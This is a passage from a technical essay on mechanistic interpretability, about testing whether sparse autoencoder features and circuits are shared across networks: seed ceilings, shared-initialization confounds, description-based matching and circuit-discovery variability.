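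| Network | Latents per SAE | Rule for a match | Share that reappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder both at least 0.7, same partner | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | 131,072 | Same | 30% |
| GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | Best decoder match at least 0.7 | About 75% |

The GPT-2 figure comes from a smaller dictionary, a more lenient rule and a different part of the network, so it does not show that GPT-2's features are easier to recover. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis with the Hungarian algorithm, which matches latents one-to-one, and got almost the same set of matched latents, so one-to-one matching does not explain the gap.

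Some studies report an average similarity instead of a share. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song et al., 2025) argues that researchers should routinely report how well independent runs agree. It measures agreement as the average cosine similarity between decoder vectors after the best one-to-one pairing, and reaches 0.80 with TopK SAEs on a language model. That average could mean that every pair scores 0.80, so all of them pass a threshold of 0.7, or that 80% of pairs score 0.95 and the rest 0.20, so only 80% pass. The figure therefore can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

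Lan and colleagues' same-model comparisons gave very different results depending on the set-up. One comparison between seeds scored 0.94 on TinyStories, but another scored only 0.376, and with SAEs trained on 100 million tokens, the filters kept just 2–4% of the pairs. The 0.376 can't be a general ceiling, because two different Gemma-2 models scored 0.70, nearly twice as high. A seed ceiling is valid only for the kind of network, SAE and score used to measure it.

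### What raises or lowers the ceiling

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, SAEs agreed less across seeds when they had larger dictionaries or allowed more latents to fire at once. Longer training increased agreement, which may help explain Lan and colleagues' low figures, since they trained on 100 million tokens and Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. Agreement was nearly constant across the network's middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one.

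SAEs that use a sparsity penalty, like those described at the start, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies found that over 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2, but they used SAEs with this penalty and smaller dictionaries.

A high ceiling does not show that an SAE is good, because a researcher could raise it by choosing a small dictionary. An SAE with a single latent would probably find much the same direction every time it was trained, but it would be useless for comparing features. It is better to choose a dictionary that suits the question and then measure its ceiling, using the same training text, dictionary size and sparsity as in the cross-network comparison.

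She should also measure the ceiling with the same matching score, text and filters that she uses to compare networks. If she matches latents across networks by activation correlation, she should use it for the ceiling too, even though decoder cosines would work between two SAEs on one network.

### Latents that reappear are not a random sample

Frequent and easily interpreted latents tend to reappear across seeds, but Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of latents without a counterpart that fired more often than the average latent shared by all nine SAEs. Some latents without a counterpart were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer,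 often non-English, words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might conclude that the network has no feature for those country names.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared GPT-2 latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs with those that reappeared in at most 5%. The stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18%. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 identified a latent's group from its description alone with 88% accuracy.

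Switching off random stable latents also damaged the reconstruction and the network's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The team used more unstable latents to make up for how rarely they fire. So SAEs can agree well on the latents that matter most to the network's output even when the ceiling over the whole dictionary is low. Together, the unstable latents span a similar subspace in each SAE, so they are not pure noise.

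A cross-network comparison can make some features look more universal than others only because the SAE recovers them more consistently across seeds. Suppose frequent latents match across two networks 60% of the time and rare ones 15%, while the seed ceiling is 80% for frequent latents and 20% for rare ones. Both groups reach three quarters of their ceiling, so the difference in match rates may come entirely from the SAE. Researchers should therefore calculate the ceiling separately for each group they compare.

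### Correct the match rate for the ceiling

A match rate needs a floor as well as a ceiling. Let m be the match rate between the networks, f the rate under the null and c the seed ceiling. Suppose a share s of the latents in network A represent features that network B also has. Those latents match at the ceiling rate and the others only at the chance rate, so

m = s·c + (1 − s)·f.

Solving for s gives the ceiling-corrected match rate:

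s = (m − f) / (c − f).

If 30% of latents match across the networks, 2% match under the null and the ceiling is 42%, the corrected rate is (30 − 2)/(42 − 2), or 70%. The two networks may have different ceilings. If the ceiling for B were 50%, the corrected rate would be 28/48, or 58%, and the researcher should report both results. She should also report the three raw rates, since the correction magnifies errors when the ceiling is close to the null rate. With a ceiling of 5% and a null rate of 2%, a match rate of 4% gives a corrected rate of 67%, and a match rate of 3% gives 33%.

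The formula assumes that shared features are as easy for an SAE to find as other features, which is doubtful when latents differ so much in stability. If 4,000 of a dictionary's 10,000 latents reappear in every SAE and the other 6,000 never do, the ceiling is 40%. With 3,000 matches across the networks and none by chance, the corrected rate is 30/40, or 75%. That is accurate for the 4,000 reproducible latents. The other 6,000 could not have matched even if B had all their features, so the true share for the whole dictionary could be anything from 30% to 90%.

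With enough SAEs per network, she can avoid the formula by finding the latents in A that reappear in, say, 95% of A's SAEs and counting how many of those have a partner in B. Like a filter for punctuation, this one uses only network A, so she should limit her claim to stable latents and report how many there were.

She could also try to reduce the variation. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the ones that reappeared most often. After a little more training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained fewer unstable latents. They designed this method to make features more reproducible within one network, and it is an open question whether it also improves comparisons between networks.

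A study that changes one thing at a time makes the ceiling easier to interpret. These match rates are invented, with a null of 5%:

| What differs between the two SAEs' set-ups | Match rate | Corrected for the top row |
|---|---|---|
| SAE seed | 50% | 100% |
| SAE seed and network seed | 45% | 89% |
| SAE seed, network seed and architecture | 35% | 67% |

Here, changing only the SAE seed removes half the matches. Retraining the network lowers the match rate by another 5 points, and changing its architecture lowers it by a further 10. Without the first two rows, a reader might attribute the whole gap between 35% and 100% to the architecture. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) also used seed variants as an upper reference in *Towards Universality*. They compared latents from a transformer with latents from Mamba, an architecture that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using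 attention to look back at earlier tokens, and concluded that most features were similar in the two models.

### SAEs that start from the same weights

Seed variation makes match rates too low, but a shared starting point can make them too high. If two SAEs have the same dimensions and seed, latent 17 in one starts with the same vectors as latent 17 in the other. Training may not move these vectors far, so the two latents may match partly because they started out the same.

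If two decoder vectors start from the same vector, move in unrelated directions, and each end up with a cosine of a to that starting vector, the cosine between them is about a². Two vectors that each keep a cosine of 0.84 to the start will have a cosine of about 0.71 with each other. That passes the usual threshold of 0.7, even if the SAEs learned from networks with nothing in common.

SAEs can share a random seed unintentionally, because many training scripts use a fixed default. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its large public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had reported positive results when they used the Hungarian algorithm to align Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed.

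Comparisons between neighbouring layers of one network are especially exposed to this problem, because the layers use the same coordinates. Lan and colleagues' comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B is less exposed because it paired latents by when they fire, and there is no reason to expect a random starting vector to respond to the same words in two separately trained networks.

Researchers using public SAEs can often check whether two of them share starting weights by applying the idea behind Zhu and colleagues' test of descent. If the SAEs were trained from independent seeds, only about one latent should be paired with the latent at the same position in the other SAE. If hundreds are, the SAEs almost certainly share starting weights. Researchers who train the SAEs themselves can save the starting weights and measure how far each vector moved.

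### How much of an SAE is still random after training

Korznikov and colleagues noticed that decoder vectors tended to stay near their starting values while the reconstruction improved quickly, and they designed three baselines to find out how much an SAE needs to learn. They trained these on real activations, mainly from the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

- a frozen decoder, whose random decoder vectors never change;
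- a frozen encoder, whose random encoder vectors never change, so that training can adjust only the thresholds at which latents fire and the decoder;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose vectors can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 to their random start.

They scored interpretability much as Heap and colleagues did, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.5 as chance. The headline scores are 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The 0.87 appears to refer to the soft-frozen version, which scored 0.88 in the detailed results for one SAE design. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

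The other tests gave similar results. In one SAE design, the fully trained version explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen version 79%, the frozen-encoder version 60% and the frozen-decoder version 58%. In a test of whether editing latents can change one fact about a city without changing others, soft-frozen SAEs did as well as trained ones, but SAEs with frozen decoders scored around 0.6, compared with 0.72–0.74.

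The soft-frozen baseline is only partly random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the start. Two unrelated vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B have a typical cosine of about 0.02, so a vector that reaches 0.6 can learn a great deal. The baseline shows that an SAE can score well while staying fairly close to where it began, but it doesn't show that an SAE can score well without learning anything.

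That finding is the more important one for universality claims, because if good SAEs can stay so close to their random start, two good SAEs with the same start can match each other just because neither moved far from it. Heap and colleagues had shown that latents can be interpretable when the network is random. Here, latents were interpretable when much of the SAE was random.

Frozen SAEs can also serve as a control for matching. The researcher trains them on both networks, each from a different random start, and applies the same matching procedure. If frozen SAEs match across the networks nearly as often as ordinary ones, the learned directions contribute little to the match rate.

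### A decoder match that rotation should have prevented

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, reports a result that a shared starting point might explain. McCann trained SAEs on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m and compared their decoder vectors directly. In the middle layers, at least 99% of latents had a match in another copy with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches had an average similarity of 0.91–0.93.

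McCann then applied the SAE for one copy to the activations of another. In most layers the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation. After he fitted and applied a rotation between the two sets of activations, the SAE explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotations looked like uniform random draws. By a standard measure, their distance from no rotation averaged 31.99, compared with 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

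These results are hard to reconcile. If two networks differ by a random rotation, their decoder vectors should match only at the chance level, which for 4,096 latents, eight per dimension, is a cosine of about 0.15, not 0.92. McCann explains this by saying that the decoder vectors agree while the encoder reads from a rotated frame. But the decoder vectors have to add up to the activations, so if the activations rotate, the decoder vectors must rotate with them.

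The puzzle would be resolved if all the SAEs began with the same random decoder vectors and moved little, because their decoders would then agree whatever the networks had learned. By the a² rule, a cosine of 0.92 between two SAEs requires each vector to keep a cosine of about 0.96 to its start. It is plausible that they moved so little, because McCann used only 65,536 tokens of training text (256 sequences of 256 tokens), compared with 8 billion in Paulo and Belrose's study. However, repeated passes over a small text can still move the vectors a long way.

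In the last layer, only 62% of latents had a match above 0.5. McCann attributes the drop to differences between copies in the weights that turn the final activations into predictions. A shared start could also produce the drop if the vectors moved further in that layer. Under a random rotation with independent starts, almost no latent should have a match above 0.5 in any layer.

Neither the preprint nor McCann's LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), states which seeds the SAEs used. A shared initialization is the most likely explanation I can see, but it is unconfirmed. McCann set pass marks in advance for several other tests, but not for the decoder comparison. He has released the code, so anyone can check the seeds or retrain the SAEs with different ones. If retraining with different seeds lowers the cosines to about 0.15, the original agreement came from the shared initialization.

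The preprint also presents decoder cosines in the high 0.9s as the standard evidence for universality, citing Bricken and colleagues among its sources. Bricken and colleagues compared two networks using activation correlation, so the puzzle does not undermine their result.

The rotation finding has to rest on other evidence, some of which is weaker than it appears. In a much smaller network that McCann trained to track nested brackets, the SAE explained 97.6–99% of the variance in another copy's activations after rotation. But it also explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the two copies share individual features.

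McCann's comparison of firing patterns is more informative. He ran activations from two copies of Pythia-70m through a single SAE and correlated how strongly each latent fired on the same tokens. Without rotation, the average correlation was 0.01–0.08, depending on the layer. With rotation, it rose to 0.25–0.44, and 15–51% of latents exceeded 0.5. Because there is only one SAE, a shared SAE initialization cannot explain this increase, and the seed ceiling does not apply, since no second SAE has to rediscover the same latents. The method still requires fitting the rotation on one set of documents and measuring the correlations on another, and it can only find features that the SAE learned.

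## Match features by their written descriptions with care

The methods so far compare latents by their vectors or activations, so the researcher first has to put the two networks in a common frame. Written descriptions seem to avoid this step. If a language model describes a latent in network A as "dates in contracts" and one in network B as "contract dates", the researcher can pair them without aligning the networks.

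### How language models write and grade descriptions

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that many later studies use:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the network and record where each latent fires.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages on which the latent fires, with the firing tokens marked. Ask it for a concise description of what they have in common.
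3. Give the description to a second model, the scorer, and test whether it can predict the latent's behaviour on other passages.

In detection scoring, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts whether the latent fires on each. If half the passages activate the latent, guessing scores about 0.5. In fuzzing, the scorer predicts whether marked tokens fit the description. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, the scorer predicts the latent's strength on every token.

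A good score means that the description separates the test passages. Heap and colleagues found that this can happen even when the network is untrained.

### Why researchers match by description

Matching by description needs no shared tokenizer and can use published descriptions, such as those that Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts for many SAEs.

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched Gemma 2 latents between layers by their weights, then used Neuronpedia's descriptions to check the matches. They had a language model judge whether the two descriptions in each pair meant the same thing, might mean the same thing, or differed. Pairs with closer weights more often had similar descriptions, so the descriptions carry information. But the judge called almost none of the pairs in the early layers the same, although the latents in those pairs still fired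 together some of the time. The team suspects that early latents are harder to describe. Two latents can therefore match even when their descriptions differ.

Descriptions can also cast doubt on a claim that a feature is *not* shared. An earlier study had identified features for depth and perspective as unique to DinoV2, a vision model trained without language. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) searched about 5,000 descriptions of latents from SigLIP, another vision model, and found latents that seemed to represent depth and perspective. The paper calls the finding anecdotal. To confirm it, someone would have to show both models the same pictures and check that the latents fire on the same ones.

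### One description can fit many latents

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined how often different latents get the same label, using 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers had used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents, some of which fired mainly in algebra, in scientific text or in several languages, according to the notes on them.

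The problem is smaller in a typical dictionary than in this sample, because many of the sampled latents concern one topic, the grammar of singular and plural. Some of the 101 latents may also represent the same feature, which the network passes from layer to layer. But that can't explain the ten latents labelled "she", which all come from a single layer and component.

Larger dictionaries often divide a feature among several latents (feature splitting), as happened with base64. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested all the coffee latents in one layer of a language model. For each latent, the researchers picked ten terms that its description should cover, such as "coffeehouse playlist" for a latent about cafés. Every latent fired on every group of terms, and none fired clearly more on its own group than on the others.

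The split can also be arbitrary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call this "incoherent splitting" and give the example of two latents that each look like a good mathematics latent when viewed alone, but fire on different mathematical terms for no discernible reason.

So "both networks have a feature for legal citations" can be true even if no latent in one SAE corresponds to a latent in the other. One SAE may divide citations by country and the other by type of court, as in the earlier example, or each may divide them arbitrarily. A judge who reads only the descriptions will still find citations in both.

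Splitting may not be the only change as an SAE grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* trained SAEs of up to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, and found that some broad latents disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further. A large SAE may therefore have one latent for legal citations in general and several for particular kinds, and the broad description would fit all of them.

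### How likely a partner is by chance

Suppose a description fits 0.1% of the latents in a dictionary of 16,384, or about 16 of them. If each latent had an independent 0.1% chance of fitting, the chance that none did would be 0.999^16,384, or less than one in ten million. A researcher who looks in network B for a latent that fits the description is nearly certain to find one, so finding it is almost no evidence that the networks share a feature.

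If a description fits a share q of latents, the chance of at least one partner among N candidates is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With 16,384 candidates, the chance of at least one accidental match is below 5% only if q, the chance that a single latent fits the description, is below about one in 320,000. A description that specific would fit about one latent in every 20 dictionaries of that size.

Many automatic descriptions are broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied about 300,000 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Over 30% contained the phrase "related to", and 13% concerned numbers. If 13% of the latents in a 16,384-latent dictionary concerned numbers, each "numbers" latent would have about 2,100 possible partners. Breadth also depends on the explainer. In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, *SAEExplainer*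 (2026) found that Neuronpedia's descriptions of latents with very different vectors tended to be broader than those from its own method.

Even if the networks share the features, descriptions may not identify the right pairs. If 16 latents in A correspond one-to-one with 16 in B and all 32 have the same description, a partner chosen by description is correct only one time in 16.

### What descriptions miss

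Explainers often see only the passages on which a unit fires most strongly. To test what this leaves out, Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose descriptions had the highest simulation scores. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences that fit the description and checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also collected sentences on which the neuron fired and checked whether those fit the description.

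The neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the examples they fired on fit. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. The combined F1 score, where 1 is a perfect description, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions were therefore informative, but much less accurate than their simulation scores suggested.

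The simulation scores were high because they came from ten passages per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001", which is very unlikely.

SAE latents should be easier to describe than these neurons, but some work still tests descriptions the same way. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) grades each description on ten of the passages that activate the latent most strongly and ten random ones.

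Showing the explainer passages that activate a feature at all strengths helps only partly. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the most strongly activating passages were specific but failed on weaker activations, while descriptions based on the whole range were sometimes too broad. For matching, an overly broad description is the worse error because it produces false matches.

A description can also fit the passages on which a latent fires without showing how often the latent stays silent on similar ones. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model passages on which a latent fires, without its description, and had the model write ten similar ones. They then measured the latent's sensitivity, the share of these new passages on which it fired. Of 1,347 latents in a Gemma 2 SAE whose descriptions scored at least 0.9,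 82 fired on at most half of the new passages. People who didn't know where each passage came from judged 79% of the new passages on which the latent stayed silent indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of those on which it fired. The test covered only about a fifth of the latents sampled, because the others fired too rarely or stopped firing when the team shortened their passages. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs.

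Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, criticizes the scores themselves, using fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 latents from GPT-2 small. In 91.3% of the passages that activated a latent, the strongest token was exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, scored 0.979, while the language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because Neuronpedia doesn't store them, but a rule that only counts marks scored 0.969 and depends much less on the reconstruction.

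There is little sign that the language models used this shortcut, but too few test items could have revealed it to be sure. The result does show that a high fuzzing score needn't come from a good description. When Chen tested 49 latents on passages cut at random points, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, compared with 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among the latents. A study that matches features by description should report a shuffled control like this one for each network. It should also run the same pipeline on both networks, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in such scores.

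### When the wording and the vectors agree

Paulo and Belrose published the descriptions of five of the pairs that they had matched by vector between two seeds, including the latent for country names in Supreme Court citations. Here are the descriptions in shortened form, with their detection scores:

| Cosine similarity | Latent in the first SAE | Its partner in the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Country names in Supreme Court citations (0.865) | Characters inside longer words (0.56) |
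| 0.27 | Articles and common words in legal language (0.91) | Punctuation or short words between clauses (0.46) |
| 0.44 | Place or institution names in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers (0.95) | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

The descriptions agree when the cosine is high and disagree when it is low, but the five pairs don't establish how reliable this pattern is. Paulo and Belrose chose the pairs with cosine below 0.7 so that the first SAE's latent had a good description and the second's had a poor one. A score of 0.46 or 0.49 is no better than guessing, so the description "punctuation marks" may be wrong about its latent. Their selection also excluded the most worrying case, in which two latents have good, similar descriptions but very different vectors.

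The first and third rows partly illustrate that case. Both latents on the left belong to the same SAE and respond to abbreviated names in legal citations. If the second SAE had a latent with a similar description, a judge would have trouble telling which of the two it matched.

### A procedure for matching by description

Description matching is a cheap way to find candidates. To turn a candidate into evidence, a researcher can take the following steps.

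The first step is to decide how specific a match has to be. The judge in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) accepts two descriptions if they are synonyms, overlap strongly, name a part and its whole, or are directly associated. That may be reasonable for grading an explainer, but in a universality test it would match "legal citations" with "Supreme Court citations". It is better to have the judge label each pair as same, broader, narrower, related or different, and to count only "same" as a match. It also helps to compare dictionaries of similar size.

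Next, she measures how often the judge accepts pairs that shouldn't match. Random pairs give the base rate, but she needs many of them. Even if the judge accepts none of 1,000, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and at that rate it would accept about 49 of 16,384 latents as matches for a single latent. Distractors are a harder test. For each candidate partner in B, she finds nine other latents in B that fire on many of the same passages, and asks the judge to pick the partner from the ten descriptions. If the judge does little better than the 10% expected by chance, the descriptions are too coarse to identify a partner.

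The judge should not know which network a description came from or which pairs are candidates. The same explainer, prompt and text should produce both sets of descriptions, or the judge may react to differences in style. A researcher can also have several explainers describe each latent. Kim, Lee and colleagues treat agreement among three explainers and three scoring methods as a sign of reliability, though they note that explainers may share biases. Latents without a reliable description should still count in the denominator of the match rate.

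The most informative step is to swap the descriptions. She takes the description of A's latent, gives it to a scorer, and tests how well it predicts when B's latent fires. Then she does the reverse. The networks need no common tokenizer, since the scorer reads plain text. These detection scores for A's descriptions are invented:

| Description | On A's latent | On its partner in B | On a similar latent in B |
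|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs of frequency | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Legal citations | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Percent signs | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The adverb description fits the partner and few other latents, which is good evidence for a match. The citation description fits the partner, but it fits another latent equally well. The percent-sign description doesn't fit the partner, so the two latents behave differently even though their descriptions looked alike.

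McCann proposes a stricter score for the same purpose. The scorer compares passages where one latent fires but a similar one does not with passages where the reverse is true. A description that fits both latents scores about 0.5. He has not tried the method on real latents, and he estimates that it costs about 32 times as much as ordinary detection scoring.

Swapping descriptions tests whether one description is true of both latents, not whether they fire together. Suppose each latent fires on half of all legal citations. If the test compares passages where a latent fires with passages that contain no citations, the description "legal citations" predicts both latents perfectly, even if they never fire on the same citation. A researcher should therefore also run 100 citations through both networks and count how many activate both latents. If each latent fires on 50 citations, we would expect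 an overlap of about 25 if they fired independently. An overlap of 45 would show that the latents divide citations in much the same way.

Last, she switches on each latent while its network generates text and checks whether the two texts change in the same way. The interventions should be equally strong, measured by how far they shift each network's predictions, because a strong enough intervention makes almost any latent's effect easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found that latents whose descriptions predict their firing poorly tended to have slightly clearer effects on the output. One such latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but what makes it fire has no simple description. Matching by descriptions of what makes latents fire would probably miss a counterpart of this latent in another network.

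Interventions can also show that features match only in their descriptions. Huang and colleagues replaced the activations of groups of neurons with the values they take on a different input, for example to make GPT-2 XL answer as if a sentence mentioned another year. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the output about as often as random neurons did. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words did much better.

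## Test whether circuits are shared

Two networks can have latents that fire on the same text and change the output in the same way, yet compute those latents differently. A claim that networks share a circuit therefore needs evidence about how the latents are computed. It also needs its own baseline, because two circuit searches in a single network often find different circuits.

### How researchers find a circuit

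Researchers draw a transformer as a graph, with an edge wherever one component can read what another has written to the residual stream. The components are attention heads and layers of neurons. The circuit for a task is the set of edges that the model needs for it. The usual way to find them is activation patching:

1. Run the model on a prompt where it does the task.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the task needs, and save the activations.
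3. Run the original prompt again, but make one edge carry its activation from the corrupted run. If the output changes, the edge matters.

ACDC, a program from Conmy et al. (2023), tries this on each edge in turn and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold. The remaining edges are the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less well.

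Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output when every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted activations. Some studies compare output probabilities, and others compare task accuracy. A necessity test instead corrupts the circuit and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The score depends on what counts as outside the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that Pythia-1.4b's accuracy was about 0.12 when they kept only a particular set of edges intact, and about 0.97 when they kept all the outgoing edges of the same components.

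### Same edges, same roles or same algorithm

Two networks may share a circuit in one sense and not in another. In the strictest sense, the same edges carry out the computation in both. This is easy to check for circuits within one model, but the order of heads in a layer is as arbitrary as that of neurons, so head 5 in one network has no natural counterpart in another. Networks with different numbers of layers or heads also have different graphs. For example, Pythia-70m has 1,324 edges and Pythia-1.4b has 80,581.

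Circuits can also share roles. To continue a repeated sequence, a transformer typically uses "previous-token" heads, which record at each token the token before it, and induction heads, which use that record to find what to copy. Researchers can look for both kinds of head in any transformer, but a shared role does not guarantee a shared computation. Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that a head can keep its role across differently worded prompts while carrying different internal signals.

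In the loosest sense, two networks share a circuit if they follow the same algorithm, whichever components carry out the steps. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that the algorithms in Pythia models stayed stable over training and across model sizes even though the components changed, so a study that compared edges would have reported a difference.

### One model can yield many circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how much circuits vary when the model and the task stay the same. The task was to copy from a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in Pythia's training text, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. For each of the five conditions, they drew three sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set. Across five Pythia models, this produced 75 circuits.

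They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either. If each circuit were a random selection of a fraction p of the model's edges, the overlap would be about p² / (2p − p²), or

p / (2 − p).

The table compares this chance level with the observed overlaps. The last column covers the core, the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions.

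| Model | Edges kept | Overlap by chance | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Core's share of circuit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 66.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 44.7% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 13.7% |

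The overlaps are far above chance, but two searches in Pythia-1.4b on the same kind of prompt shared only about 56% of their edges. Changing the frequency band lowered the overlap only slightly.

The low figure for the core of Pythia-1.4b comes largely from requiring an edge to appear in all five circuits, so it is weak evidence that each band needs its own circuit. Suppose a search finds each useful edge with a probability of 80%. An edge then has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of appearing in all five circuits, but a 94% chance of appearing in at least three. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the edges that appeared in at least three conditions, they closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model except Pythia-70m, which could barely do the task.

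They also tested whether the edges found for only one band were specialized for it. In Pythia-1.4b, adding these edges to the core raised accuracy by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.01. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the original band. The searches apparently found different routes through the model that worked about equally well.

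To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, each model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Separate tests confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. In these networks, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

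In Pythia-1.4b, however, circuits found on common tokens scored only 71.7% on rarer ones, while circuits found on rarer tokens scored 92.1% on common ones. The team attributes this to size, since the rarer-token circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-token circuits. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

Variation within one model is therefore the baseline for judging differences between models. If two searches in the same model overlap by 0.385, an overlap of 0.37 between models would not be evidence that their circuits differ. To measure this baseline, a researcher has to repeat the search in each model, with new prompts each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.

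Méloux and colleagues (2025) had already found a more extreme version of the problem in small networks trained on Boolean functions. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team listed every candidate explanation of each network and found that several circuits could reproduce a network without error, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. So if a researcher finds the same circuit in two networks, each may also contain other circuits that explain the behaviour equally well, and those may not match.

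Circuits can fail to transfer even between variants of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the prompts for several tasks and tested each circuit on the other variants of its task. Circuits transferred in fewer than half of the pairs. Among the 136 pairs of variants, those that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45 between their most important edges, compared with 0.54 for those that transferred both ways. This difference is too small for overlap to replace the transfer test.

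### Two accounts of the same weights

Researchers can also agree on which weights matter but disagree about what those weights compute. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their small networks combine two group elements, a and b, by multiplying the matrices that represent them. In this account, the network scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. The trace is largest when c equals ab.

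*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture on reorderings of five and of six objects, and reached a different conclusion. In its account, each neuron checks whether the combined reordering puts a certain object in a certain place, and the network never multiplies matrices.

For example, suppose a neuron checks whether an object ends up in place 1. It receives one number from each input:

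| Middle place | If the first reordering moves the object there | If the second reordering moves that place's contents to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

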